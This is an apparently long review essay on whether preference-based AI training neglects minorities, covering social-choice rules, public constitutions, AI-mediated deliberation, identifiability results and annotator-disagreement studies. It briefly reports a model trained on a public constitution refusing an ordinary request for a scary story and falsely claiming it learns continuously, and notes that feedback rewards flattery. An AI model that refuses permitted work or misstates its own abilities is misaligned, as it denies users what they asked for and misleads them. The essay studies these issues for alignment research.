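Suppose three students choose answer A, which covers essays and deadlines, over answer B, which covers the Pell Grant. One already has the money for college, one has never heard of the grant, and one found B badly written. The pooled data include their three identical choices but not the reasons. If the developers add an answer about a state scholarship, the first student won't need it, the second may need it badly, and the third will care mostly about how well it is written. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, so a model that learns only the preferences is unlikely to extend them to new options in ways people would endorse.

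Some values also can't be measured on a common scale. Their example is a choice between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. Someone may be unable to call either option better. If the two were exactly equal in value, a slightly higher salary abroad would make moving the better option, but for many people it wouldn't. Assigning each option a single number can't represent this view, and Harsanyi's argument for adding utilities assumes that everyone has such numbers. A reward model can only treat the choice as a preference for one option or a near-tie.

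Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that annotators usually don't report their own wishes. Developers ask them which answer is more helpful, harmless or truthful, so they are judging answers against a standard. For a general-purpose assistant, that standard would be the ideal of a good assistant, who doesn't presume to know what a person wants, leaves hard choices to her and refuses to harm others on her behalf. Such an assistant would ask about a student's finances or mention the grant briefly, even if most students had preferred a different answer.

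This changes what the comparisons mean, but not how the usual training combines them. If 80% of annotators think a helpful answer covers essays and 20% think it must cover money, a single reward model still averages the two readings of "helpful". The proposal therefore depends on how people would agree on one reading.

### Objections in place of totals

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw on several theories of agreement, including the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's view that a principle must be one nobody could reasonably reject. Suppose a company asks users whether they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, and most say yes. Averaging their answers favours the model. But copyright holders can object on grounds of ownership, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving them a veto. For judgements of harm, they suggest choosing annotators from the people most affected, or even giving all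 the weight to whoever objects most strongly.

One simple version compares objections person by person. In the A-or-B example, always giving A lowers each low-income student's utility by 5, while always giving B lowers everyone else's by 1. The strongest individual objection is to A, so B wins whether low-income students are 20% of the population or 2%. Maximizing average utility would mean choosing A once their share fell below a sixth.

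Comparing objections can also give a different result from max-min. In the earlier example, max-min selected answer C over D because C was better for the worst-off 1% of users. But their objection to D is worth only 0.05, while each other user's objection to C is worth 0.8, so comparing objections selects D.

The numbers are only an illustration, since Scanlon weighs reasons, not just amounts of utility. Someone who dislikes reading about money has a weaker complaint than someone who can't pay for college, even if both feel equally strongly. Accounting for this difference is an advantage over pooled comparisons, but somebody has to judge which objections are reasonable. Strict person-by-person comparison also has an unattractive result, since it would require imposing a loss of 4.9 on each of a thousand others to spare one student a loss of 5.

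When people can't agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that developers could use norms people would hypothetically accept, and that groups could run separate systems if neither system affects outsiders much. Where a system does harm outsiders, they hope for at least minimal safety standards. They also expect people to agree on norms more easily than on how to compare everyone's utilities, which seems right for broad principles. Hypothetical agreement is riskier for a minority, though, because developers who imagine its objections may miss the important ones.

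### A constitution written by the public

In Constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a language model uses it to judge which of two answers is better. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested whether the public could supply the principles. They recruited 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, to vote on short statements and add their own on a platform called Polis. The participants cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements, which the researchers cut to 275 by removing duplicates and anything nonsensical, offensive or irrelevant.

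Polis sorted the voters into two opinion groups, one almost twice as large as the other. Huang and colleagues then scored each statement s by its group-aware consensus:

GAC(s) = P(agree | group 1) × P(agree | group 2).

The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in the constitution already used by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The lowest score they accepted was about 0.72. A statement with 95% support in the larger group and 70% in the smaller one would score 0.67 and fail, although about 86% of all voters agreed with it. Multiplying the two groups' levels of support gives them equal weight whatever their size, so the smaller group can block a statement.

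Only the groups that the clustering finds have that power. If 5% of voters, all in the smaller group, opposed a statement that everyone else supported, agreement in their group would still be about 86%, and the statement would pass easily. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process a kind of majority rule, which overstates the problem for the smaller of the two opinion groups but is fair for a minority of 5%. Even a serious objection from such a minority counts only as a few missing votes in the formula.

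Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. About half the concepts in the two documents overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities.

| Measure | Model with the public's constitution | Model with Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Language-understanding test | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
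| Social bias, nine categories | lower in all nine | higher in all nine |
| Match with US political opinions | 2 to 3 points lower for every political group | higher for every political group |

The last row is surprising because the public's own principles made the model's answers less like the public's opinions. Huang and colleagues think this happened because the model declined to give political opinions more often, following principles about impartiality. People may want an assistant to behave differently from how they do, which supports the claim that norms and preferences are separate targets.

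But the constitution only partly replaced pooled preferences. Both models also learned helpfulness from the same human comparisons, so a minority that lost out in those comparisons would have lost out in both models.

The written principles also needed interpretation. One was to choose the response that is "least scary", and the model refused to write a very scary story about death when asked, which is probably not what voters had in mind. Another favoured signs of learning from mistakes, and the model claimed that it learned continuously, although the constitution also called for truthfulness. Huang and colleagues gave the principles no weights or order of priority, so the model had to resolve conflicts between them. They also had no direct measure of how well the model followed the principles, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that earlier research had not investigated whether models trained this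 way follow any specific principle.

Selecting statements by consensus also left out the disagreements that most needed settling. Voters split over whether AI should put the common good above individual rights, and over whether it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither statement entered the constitution, so the model had no agreed rule for choosing between these priorities.

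### Drafting a statement that a group can accept

Polis participants vote without having to answer each other's criticisms. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024) describes a system that handles some of this exchange of criticism. Tessler and colleagues named it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and tested it on small groups in the UK discussing topics such as Brexit, immigration and childcare.

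Each group member writes an opinion. A language model drafts possible group statements, a reward model predicts how members would rank them, and a voting rule uses the predicted rankings to choose a draft. Members then criticise the chosen draft, and the system revises it. Tessler and colleagues trained the system to maximise the group's approval, so it still combines preferences. But members approve a public statement after giving their reasons, and they can object to its wording.

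In experiments with 5,734 people, participants rated the system's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased than those of human mediators. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that just over 56% preferred the system's statements. Groups were less divided afterwards, but sharing opinions alone did not reduce division.

The system worked members' criticisms, including the minority's, into its revised statements. Tessler and colleagues also estimated that minority members' opinions had a noticeable weight in the winning text. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) objects that this result holds only on average, so the system could still ignore the minority in a particular group. It proposes a guarantee that minorities can avoid the statements they most oppose. One model for this is the proportional veto from voting theory, which lets a group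 of 20% rule out about a fifth of the options but a group of 2% only about a fiftieth, however serious its objection.

A statement can also win approval by being vague. Every student could endorse "the assistant should give students the information they need", which leaves open whether the assistant should mention the Pell Grant. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports a deeper criticism by Volpe, who argues that Habermas did not make consensus the goal of deliberation, and that optimising for it may conflict with people's freedom to reason together. As a partial remedy, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) suggests statements that set out what the group agrees on and where it still disagrees. This is more honest than a forced consensus, and a proportional slate of statements would go further by showing each position separately. But a developer who needs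 one rule for the assistant would still have to choose between the positions.

### Juries that vote without deliberating

Agreements also go out of date. Freedman worries that a system trained on one period's values could hold back later moral change, so she proposes adaptive pluralistic alignment, which keeps a jury of personal reward models current. Developers periodically collect a few comparisons from new participants, fit new jurors and retire the oldest. If the population's values move by at most δ per period and the jury covers the last k periods, the error from outdated jurors is at most (k − 1)δ/2. For a jury covering five periods, this limit is 2δ, the most that values could move in two periods.

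She tested the voting stage with simulated jurors from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, whose moral outlooks she specified by hand. Mixed juries had ten members from each century, and their answers on gender equality and on marriage depended on the voting rule. Plurality voting and instant run-off most often picked the answer that an all-16th-century jury favoured, while the Borda and Copeland rules most often picked the all-20th-century jury's answer. None of the four rules usually picked a 21st-century favourite.

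Unlike people in a discussion, these jurors can't explain an objection or be persuaded by one. A juror with a lot at stake also gets only one vote, like everyone else.

### Who gets a seat

All three procedures depend on who takes part. Huang and colleagues excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI because pilot runs without this screen had produced poor data. Their survey company's tools also could not balance the sample by race. In discussions, group size matters too, because a mediator can't include an objection that nobody raises. If five people are picked at random, there is a 77% chance that none belongs to a minority that makes up 5% of the population.

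Some people will choose not to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation run with AI, especially if they were sceptical of the technology. Time is another barrier. *Habermolt* (2026) notes that although AI speeds up the mediator's work, participants still have to read, write and return as the discussion develops. Low-income students with jobs may find it harder to make the time.

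The organisers also decide what the participants may discuss. Huang and colleagues, for instance, removed a proposal that the AI should report illegal activity, because the model could not do so. That was a sensible technical judgement, but it also kept the public from voting on whether a system should have that power. In *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, Moats and Ganguly (2025) reviewed ten projects that OpenAI funded in 2023 to design public input into AI. They found that the projects shared several largely unspoken assumptions, and they encourage participation that starts outside the technology industry.

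### Limits that come before any agreement

A fair procedure can still produce a bad norm if enough participants want one. Kazeev and Phan (2026) make this objection to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*. They would set minimum requirements first. The system should aim for competence, meaning that it solves the user's actual problem, but no gain in competence can outweigh the constraints of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. A model may write a persuasive sales pitch but may not invent a customer's testimonial. When it can't satisfy every constraint, it should refuse. People's differing values can shape its style and its choices among legitimate trade-offs, but only once it meets the minimum requirements.

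Kazeev and Phan accept that this excludes many preferences people have. Where bribery is an ordinary way to get things done, a model fitted to local preferences would help arrange bribes, but theirs would not. They think the exclusion matches what people want on reflection, since users say they value honesty even though their feedback rewards flattery.

Such limits can protect a minority from a hostile majority, but they can also exclude the minority's own values, and someone still has to set them. Kazeev and Phan try to reduce the discretion this involves by tying each limit to an outside test, such as how well a model's forecasts match events. These tests work best for accuracy. For honesty and lawfulness, they concede that how strictly developers enforce the limits depends on what users and institutions will tolerate. They would let a model omit information when the law requires it, preferably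 with a notice, but not assert something false.

The floor of agreed norms does little for the low-income student. An answer about application essays and deadlines can be accurate, honest and lawful without mentioning the Pell Grant. It fails her only on competence, and developers still have to decide how much her problem counts when one answer has to serve many students with different problems.

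## Can comparisons reveal how strongly people care and which group they belong to?

How much the low-income student's problem should count depends on how much she has at stake and how many students are like her. Most alternatives to pooled training need at least one of these facts, and a pool of anonymous comparisons often contains neither.

### Different populations, identical data

In the A-or-B example (80% prefer A by 1, 20% prefer B by 5), A wins 58.6% of comparisons, although mean utility favours B by 0.2. If every student instead preferred A by about 0.35, A would still win 58.6% of comparisons, but mean utility would favour A. A developer who has only the pooled comparisons can't tell which population produced them, however many comparisons they collect.

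A 50–50 split is just as ambiguous. Everyone may be indifferent, or half may prefer A by 5 units of utility while the other half prefer B by 5. A and B have the same average utility in both cases, so a defender of averaging doesn't need to tell the cases apart. But someone who wants to protect the worst-off would look for a compromise only if the population is divided.

Asking about more prompts doesn't help. Because σ(d) + σ(−d) = 1, two people with exactly opposite preferences produce, on average, one choice of each answer, just as two indifferent people do. Replacing every such pair with two indifferent people wouldn't change the pooled choice rate on any question. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves more generally that if two descriptions of a population imply the same choice rates on each question, anonymous comparisons can't tell them apart, however many questions are asked.

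Siththaranjan and colleagues prove (Theorem 3.4) that any algorithm that always returns the same scores for the same comparison data will fail to rank answers by mean utility for some population, even with unlimited comparisons of every pair. For example, suppose students always pick the answer they prefer, and 80% prefer A to B by 1 unit of utility. If the other 20% prefer B by 1, mean utility favours A by 0.6. If they prefer B by 5, it favours B by 0.2. In both cases 80% of students choose A, so the algorithm receives the same data and its ranking is wrong for at least one of the two populations.

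Shirali and colleagues prove a similar result for noisy choices, including those that follow the Bradley–Terry model. Halpern and colleagues give the one exception, a choice probability that rises linearly with the margin, which would make averaging choices equivalent to averaging margins.

Group sizes are also hard to recover. If the majority picks A 73% of the time, a 58.6% rate across everyone could come from a 20% minority that almost never picks A, or from a 40% minority that picks it 37% of the time. The position paper *Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure for Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) argues that when groups conflict, developers can't recover both the groups' shares and their preferences from pooled comparisons, however many they collect.

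In one of its simulations, two groups had opposing preferences over five attributes, and the reward model fitted to the pooled data gave almost no weight to any attribute. The model's typical error was about 9 percentage points for the pooled choice rates but about 25 for the groups' own rates (mean squared errors of 0.008 and 0.06 to 0.07). In another simulation, the ratio of within-group error to pooled error grew from 1.08 to 4.32 as the groups became more different.

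These simulations show that a model can fit the pooled data well but predict the groups in it badly. They don't show that every method would fail, and Shirali and colleagues allow that additional assumptions might make it possible to infer user types from anonymous data. The position paper asks researchers to disclose who is in the groups, how well the model predicts each group, how much the data leave undetermined, and how far the results depend on the assumed mix of groups.

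Even unlimited choices from one person can't establish how strongly she prefers one answer to another if the noise in her choices is unknown. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) lets that noise vary between prompts and shows that choice rates determine only the margin, or strength of preference, divided by the noise. A student who picks A 73% of the time may prefer it by a margin of 1 with ordinary noise, or by a margin of 5 with five times as much noise, perhaps because the answers are long and she is in a hurry. The standard model rules out this ambiguity by assuming equal noise everywhere.

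### Two linked choices, or one choice among three

Suppose the company asks each student to compare A and B twice, and each student chooses independently both times. If everyone prefers A by 0.35, 34% of students pick A both times. In the A-or-B population, 43% do, because a student who picked A once is probably in the majority and so likely to pick A again. For the 50–50 split, the figures are 25% if everyone is indifferent and 49% if there are two opposed camps. The company only needs to record which two choices came from the same student, not anyone's name or income.

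Asking each person the same question twice supplies only two numbers, but a population with two groups has three unknowns: the minority's share and each group's choice rate. Asking a third time would identify all three, and so might questions about other answers if people's preferences follow a known pattern.

Halpern and colleagues describe two results that use such a pattern. In both, a person's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's known features. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis assume Bradley–Terry choices, while *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026), by Ge and others, assumes that people always pick the answer they prefer. Under some further conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the entire distribution of preferences.

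Halpern and colleagues add that developers could then optimise any welfare function they liked, but this holds only if the model also fixes the zero point of each person's utility scale. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, the only welfare functions that rank answers in the same order for every set of utilities consistent with people's choices are weighted sums of those utilities, plus a constant. That excludes max-min and the product of utilities, since each depends on where the zero points lie. Modelling each person's utility as a weighted sum of features does set a zero point, but only by assumption.

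Knowing which choices came from the same person can also improve DPO. Standard DPO doesn't account for how much the difference in reward between two answers varies from person to person, and this variation can't be measured from anonymous data. Shirali and colleagues estimate it from pairs of choices by the same person. They train an extra model to predict how often one person picks the same answer twice, subtract the square of the rate at which people overall pick that answer, and divide the result by the square of the logistic function's slope. In a simulation with 40 possible answers and three equally common types of user, standard DPO favoured the middle of the range. The corrected version favoured the same two regions as the policy with the highest average reward.

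In the A-or-B example, the correction would probably make the error worse. Strong preferences have saturated, so even at the true average margin the estimated variance is 1.4 instead of 5.76. Starting from the pooled fit, the correction would raise A's lead from 0.35 to about 0.55, as if averaging had shrunk that lead rather than created it. Knowing how much people disagree is therefore not enough when a few of them have very large margins.

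Developers could instead ask for the best of three answers. Suppose they add a reworded version of B that every student values exactly as much as B. The A-or-B population and the population that uniformly prefers A by 0.35 still give identical results on every pair. But when students choose among all three, 46% of the A-or-B population pick A, compared with 41% of the uniform population. (This assumes that students choose each answer with probability proportional to the exponential of its utility, the usual extension of Bradley–Terry.) Halpern and colleagues report a proof by Cherapanamjeri and others that best-of-three choices identify preferences almost completely under certain structural conditions. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites the work of Chidambaram and others as a reason to collect "ternary" or otherwise richer feedback.

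### Response times

People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. The drift-diffusion model, standard in psychology, describes a person gathering noisy evidence until it reaches a boundary b in favour of one answer or −b in favour of the other. The evidence drifts at a rate equal to her margin. If we ignore her decision times, her choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with β = 2b.

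Response times keep falling as the margin grows, even after choices have almost stopped changing. With b = 0.5, a student with a margin of 5 takes on average 43% as long as a student with a margin of 1. If her margin rose from 5 to 50, she would pick B only slightly more often but decide about ten times as fast.

Echenique and colleagues count each choice as +1 or −1, multiply it by a weight that depends on the response time t, and take the average. For very quick decisions, the weight is roughly b/t. They prove that if the parameter b is known, the expected value of this average is exactly the mean margin, whatever the mix of people. If b is unknown, they estimate it from the response times, mostly the fastest ones, and the average still converges to the mean margin. The method works even if everyone is anonymous and makes only one choice.

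The method's main assumption is that everyone has the same boundary, the amount of evidence they need before deciding. If a minority student with a margin of 5 needs twice as much evidence as a majority student with a margin of 1, she takes almost as long to decide, and the method underestimates how much she cares. The method also assumes that the evidence is equally noisy for everyone. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for unequal boundaries and for time spent taking in the options, but reading two long chatbot answers could take up most of the recorded time. Standard alignment datasets don't include response times yet, although they would be easy to record.

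### Coarse quality labels

Some reward models give each answer a mean utility and a standard deviation, as distributional preference learning does. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that pairwise choices can't determine the scale of either, because doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves the predicted choices unchanged.

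Their remedy is to ask whether each answer is above a low quality threshold τ₁ and a high one τ₂. Let z₁ and z₂ be the standard normal scores for the shares of judgements above each threshold. If utilities follow a normal distribution, the standard deviation s and the mean r are

s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s·z₁.

With thresholds at 0 and 1, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is about 1 if 84% of judgements are above 0 and 50% are above 1. If only 60% are above 0 and 50% are still above 1, the mean is unchanged but the standard deviation is about 4, so opinions differ far more.

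The normal distribution fits poorly when a small group has a lot at stake. Suppose 80% of students value an answer about the Pell Grant at 0 and the rest value it at 5, and each judgement has normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. The true mean is 1, but with thresholds at 1 and 3 the formulas give about −1.2, because they treat the 20% as the tail of a single wide distribution.

Fang and colleagues report better reward models and better policies on four datasets with divided preferences. However, the datasets mostly lacked quality labels, so they generated them with existing reward models and language-model judges. If those models already undervalue what a minority needs, the labels will too. Labels from people would avoid this, but would require "good" to mean the same thing to everyone.

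### Feedback from every type of user

Knowing who made each choice lets developers study people separately, although strong preferences remain hard to measure. If a student with a margin of 5 compared A and B 100 times, choosing independently each time, she would have a 51% chance of picking B every time. Her record would then look the same as that of someone with a margin of 50. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) analyses this kind of repetition, assuming that β is known and repeated choices are independent. But real people remember their earlier answers, and they rarely give many. The paper cites a dataset from January 2024 with 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

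Shirali and colleagues consider much richer data, in which one representative of every user type labels each pair. They show that developers can then train a policy directly and, with enough data, reach the one with the highest average reward. The trick is to use only the pairs on which all the representatives agree. Under the Bradley–Terry model, σ(d)/σ(−d) = e^d, so

P(all pick A)/P(all pick B) = exp(sum of the representatives' margins).

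The logistic function distorts each person's choice rate, but the distortions cancel in this ratio.

In the A-or-B example, suppose a panel has four majority students and one minority student. Their margins add up to 4·1 − 5 = −1, so when the panel is unanimous, it chooses B 73% of the time. This correctly shows that B has the higher mean utility. But the panel is unanimous only 0.7% of the time, so the company would discard more than 99% of its labelled pairs.

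Shirali and colleagues prove that if there are more than three types and choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, every direct loss that reliably finds the best policy must discard all the pairs on which the types disagree. Roughly, the reason is that the frequency of each split depends on the individual margins as well as on their average, so a loss that used the splits would give different policies for populations with the same average margin. The theorem covers losses that depend on the prompt and answers only through the trained policy and the starting one.

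In their experiment with simulated users who preferred long, short or medium-length text, the unanimity method raised the share of test pairs that the trained policy ordered correctly from 67.4% to 71.7%. However, the researchers built its training set by resampling the three users' choices on every pair until all three agreed, which would require many more labels with real people.

Developers can use all the data if they give up direct training. They can fit a separate reward model for each type, average the scores, relabel the comparisons with the averages, and then run DPO. This takes more training and storage and requires enough data on every type.

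### Choosing whom to ask

With a limited budget, developers also have to decide whose answers to collect. *Who Should We Listen to More?* starts with a language model's guesses about each person's choices and replaces some of them with human labels. The priority of a question is approximately

estimated error × importance of the person × (current accuracy + 0.5)^(ρ − 1).

Current accuracy is 1 minus the average squared error of the labels for that person. A lower ρ gives more priority to people whom the labels represent poorly. With ρ = −5, someone with accuracy 0.77 gets about 1.6 times the priority of someone with accuracy 0.87, other things being equal.

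In tests with synthetic preferences, having humans label 20% of comparisons closed 75–86% of the average gap between training entirely on AI labels and training entirely on correct ones. Choosing informative questions mattered more than choosing whom to favour. In two of the datasets, changing the priorities moved each measure of the trained policy's accuracy for people in the training data by at most 0.13 percentage points, while the method beat random selection by at least 0.37 points.

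The method estimates errors using three other language models, so it can miss a mistake that they all share. Suppose every model gives a 90% chance that a student will pick A. The estimated squared error is 0.09, and her question gets a low priority. If she actually always picks B, the true error is 0.81. The method also measures only how well the labels predict people's choices. It directs effort towards people whose choices the models predict badly, and these may not be the people with the most at stake.

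### The incentive to exaggerate

Once intensity counts, people have a reason to overstate it. Suppose the company asks students to state their margins and picks the answer with the higher average. If everyone reports honestly, B's average is 0.2 higher. If majority students claim a margin of 2 instead of 1, A's average is 0.6 higher, and minority students then have a reason to claim 10.

Capping the scale stops the escalation but can remove the information about how strongly people care. If everyone rates their preferred answer 1 and the other 0, A averages 0.8 and B averages 0.2, which are just the shares of people who prefer each answer. A student who knows how response times are used can also manipulate them by clicking faster. For quick choices, halving the response time roughly doubles the choice's weight.

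With only two answers, comparisons leave less room for strategy, because the only strategy is to pick one's favourite every time. Even so, if majority students always picked A, instead of picking it 73% of the time, A's fitted lead would rise from 0.35 to 1.39. With more than two answers, the Borda count rewards misreporting.

Paid contractors have little reason to do this, but customers and organised campaigns might. One remedy is to give each person a fixed number of points to divide among many questions, so that putting more on one question leaves her with less influence on the others. Her allocation shows which questions matter most to her, but not whether she has more at stake overall than someone else.

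### What pooled comparisons can still support

| Objective | With pooled comparisons alone | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Broad acceptability (Borda count) | can be computed | nothing |
| Winning majority contests (Copeland, Nash learning) | can be computed | nothing |
| Highest average utility | only approximately, except in special populations | margins on a common scale |
| Proportional representation | can match choice rates, but not the shares of people's favourites | first choices or whole rankings |
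| Protecting the worst-off group | not possible in general | groups, a common scale and a zero point |
| Personalisation | not possible | several choices linked to each user |
| Agreed norms | not possible | people's reasons and objections |

Comparison data works best for objectives that define a good answer by how it does in comparisons. But even the Borda count, which is one of these, depends on which alternatives developers sample. Shirali and colleagues estimated utilities for 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys and found that changing the sampling could alter the Borda ranking for 306 of them, and the top option for 136. In half of the affected cases, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability between options was enough.

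For average utility, a developer who is content with a worst-case guarantee can use Nash learning, which needs only pooled rates. But anyone who uses Harsanyi's argument to rank B above A in the Pell Grant case needs to know the margins. The argument for averaging utilities is therefore also an argument for collecting more than anonymous comparisons, as are the arguments for max-min and personalisation.

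## Does minority neglect appear in real feedback and trained models?

The theory shows that an averaged objective can neglect a minority, but not how often this happens or how much anyone loses, so the harm could still be small in practice. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) claim in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* that minimising expected loss over a population pulls a model towards a synthetic centre and erases minority viewpoints. They present their pilot, which used four models and 91 synthetic prompts, as a demonstration of a gap in evaluation, not as a population-level benchmark.

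Better evidence has to start with the feedback. If annotators disagree only through carelessness, averaging loses nothing worth keeping.

### Disagreement among real annotators

PRISM is one of the datasets on which personalised reward models brought little benefit. According to *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), its 1,500 participants include census-representative samples from the UK and the US. Each rating links to the rater's profile, and participants received no guidelines on what makes a good answer. PRISM should be a good place to look for minorities because its participants are international and many of its prompts concern contested values.

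But *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) points out that only one person judged each prompt, so PRISM has no cases of two people disagreeing about the same answers. Two participants who chose differently may have different tastes or may have asked about different things, or one may have been careless. It is hard to tell which from their choices alone.

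Unlike PRISM, HateXplain has overlapping annotations, with three crowdworkers labelling each of its 20,148 posts as hate speech, offensive or normal. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) found that annotators disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. For 42.6% of the disputed posts in the test set, annotators split only between "hate speech" and "offensive". Muhumuza and colleagues take this as a sign that annotators draw the line between the two in different places.

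Random labeling errors could produce similar figures. If all annotators shared one standard but made errors one time in five, they would disagree on about 48% of posts. "Offensive" also lies between the other two labels, so random errors would often involve it.

The words that annotators highlighted to justify their labels are better evidence against carelessness. When two annotators labelled a borderline post differently, the words they highlighted overlapped about as much as when two annotators agreed (an average of 0.586 compared with 0.568, on a scale from 0 to 1). So these annotators had probably read the post properly. But a single person can also waver about where offence becomes hatred, and Muhumuza and colleagues accept that they can't separate real differences in threshold from noise with only three annotators per post and no information about who they are.

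They also trained classifiers on the labels. One trained on majority votes matched the majority label on 80% of the posts where annotators agreed and 58% of those where they didn't. On the disputed posts, it matched a dissenting annotator 29% of the time. A classifier trained on the full split between annotators reached only 31%, as did one that averaged separate outputs for each of 106 annotators.

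A classifier that must give each post a single label has to choose one view, even if its training data preserved the disagreement. These results are still weak evidence of neglect, because the dissenters on different posts may not belong to any lasting group, and the experiment used a small text classifier, not a chatbot.

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) look for another kind of loss, which they call preference-validity compression. It occurs when people find several answers acceptable but training keeps only the most popular one. For example, one person may accept 1957, the year Malaya became independent, as the date of Malaysia's independence, while another may accept 1963, the year Malaysia was formed.

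Twenty Malaysian participants judged whether answers to 107 prompts were acceptable, with three answers and three people per prompt. On 79% of the prompts, at least two answers were each acceptable to two or more of the three people. Picking a single winner for those prompts would therefore discard an answer that a majority accepted.

The 79% is weak evidence, because participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have shown the same pattern. The participants' written reasons are more persuasive, since some describe a coherent local or practical point of view.

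Even so, the discarded answers had majority support, so the people who lose them aren't necessarily a minority. Chua and colleagues also didn't train a model, and ordinary RLHF would drop a popular second-choice answer only under strong optimisation.

Noise is a poor explanation when ratings differ systematically between groups of annotators. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany on 1,761 prompt-answer pairs about gender-related topics, with about three raters per pair. In its regression, men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did.

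But people within each group also disagreed a lot. Among people of the same gender, politics or ethnicity, agreement on toxicity ratings was only 0.33 to 0.44, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some real disagreement follows group lines, but much of it is individual taste or noise, and the ratings can't separate those two.

### Changing the feedback and how training combines it

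Ali and colleagues then trained seven language models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on these ratings. To test whether the source of the feedback matters, they trained some copies on feedback from only one group and others on the same amount from a contrasting group. GPT-4o-mini, another language model, scored the results.

Copies of the model trained on liberals' feedback scored 4.9 points higher on emotional awareness than copies trained on conservatives' feedback. Copies trained on White people's feedback scored 4.6 points higher on the same measure than those trained on Black people's. Copies trained on women's feedback scored 3.5 points lower on toxicity than those trained on men's.

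These differences come from replacing one group's feedback entirely with another's. If the effect is proportional to a group's share, raising a group from 20% to 50% of the feedback would move its score by only about 1.5 points, although an average over many prompts could hide large changes on a few.

The scores also depend on how GPT-4o-mini rates emotional awareness. Its ratings agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but they may fit one group's standard better than another's. Ali and colleagues didn't ask each group which of the trained models served it better, so the experiment shows that the source of the feedback changes the models' behaviour, but not which groups benefit.

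Another of their experiments comes closer to testing the effect of the training objective. It kept the raters and base models the same and changed only how the training data handled disagreement.

| Handling of disagreement | Change in toxicity | What the training data keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 | about three ratings per pair |
| Average rating, rounded | −0.229 | one label per pair |
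| Majority vote | −0.158 | one label per pair |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 | one label per pair |
| Unanimous ratings only | −0.039 | about 15% of the pairs |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority vote did. Ali and colleagues conclude that majority vote suppresses minority perspectives and that disagreement carries useful information. The second claim is well supported. Like majority vote, averaging reduces each pair to one label, but it worked almost as well as keeping every rating, probably because an average on a five-point scale still reflects how strongly people felt. Using a coarser, binary scale also lowered the toxicity reduction from 0.242 to 0.198.

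The claim about minorities is harder to support. Using one rater's label for each pair preserves every group's expected share of the labels, but did no better than majority vote. If majority vote did badly because it discarded minority views, single ratings should have done better, unless their extra noise cancelled the benefit. The poor result for unanimous ratings may reflect how little data was left.

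The experiment also isn't evidence against averaging, which nearly tied for first place. It measures toxicity, and a model can become less toxic by everyone's standard while still ignoring what a minority wants.

The choice of training algorithm mattered more than any of the group contrasts. When Ali and colleagues trained models for both low toxicity and high emotional awareness, DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159, while group relative policy optimisation, a reinforcement-learning method, lowered it by only 0.020 on the same amount of data. Comparisons between released models therefore need caution, because those models differ in many such choices at once.

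### The range of views in released models

Zhang and colleagues compared people and released models on the same prompts. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and chose among four answers. The researchers had selected three answers to express different values, and the fourth was a Llama model's default answer.

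The main analysis used two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression. Each person got a score from 0 to 1 on each dimension, based on the answers they chose. A language-model judge then scored free-form answers from 21 models on the same dimensions.

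In every country, people's scores were spread around a balanced centre. The models' English answers fell almost entirely toward the secular-rational and self-expression ends of the two dimensions. Only 41% of people scored at least as high as the lowest model score on both dimensions.

Some of the difference in spread comes from how the study measured it. If the prompts were divided evenly, a person's score on one dimension averages about seven choices. Someone who picked at random among the three selected answers would get a score with a standard deviation of about 0.15. A model's score averages three times as many prompts, so it varies less by chance.

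However, neither chance nor averaging people's preferences explains why the models cluster in one corner. A model trained on the average preferences of these 15,000 people should end up near their centre, but the released models were well to one side of it. They also fit many people with ordinary views badly, so this is not simply a majority outvoting a minority.

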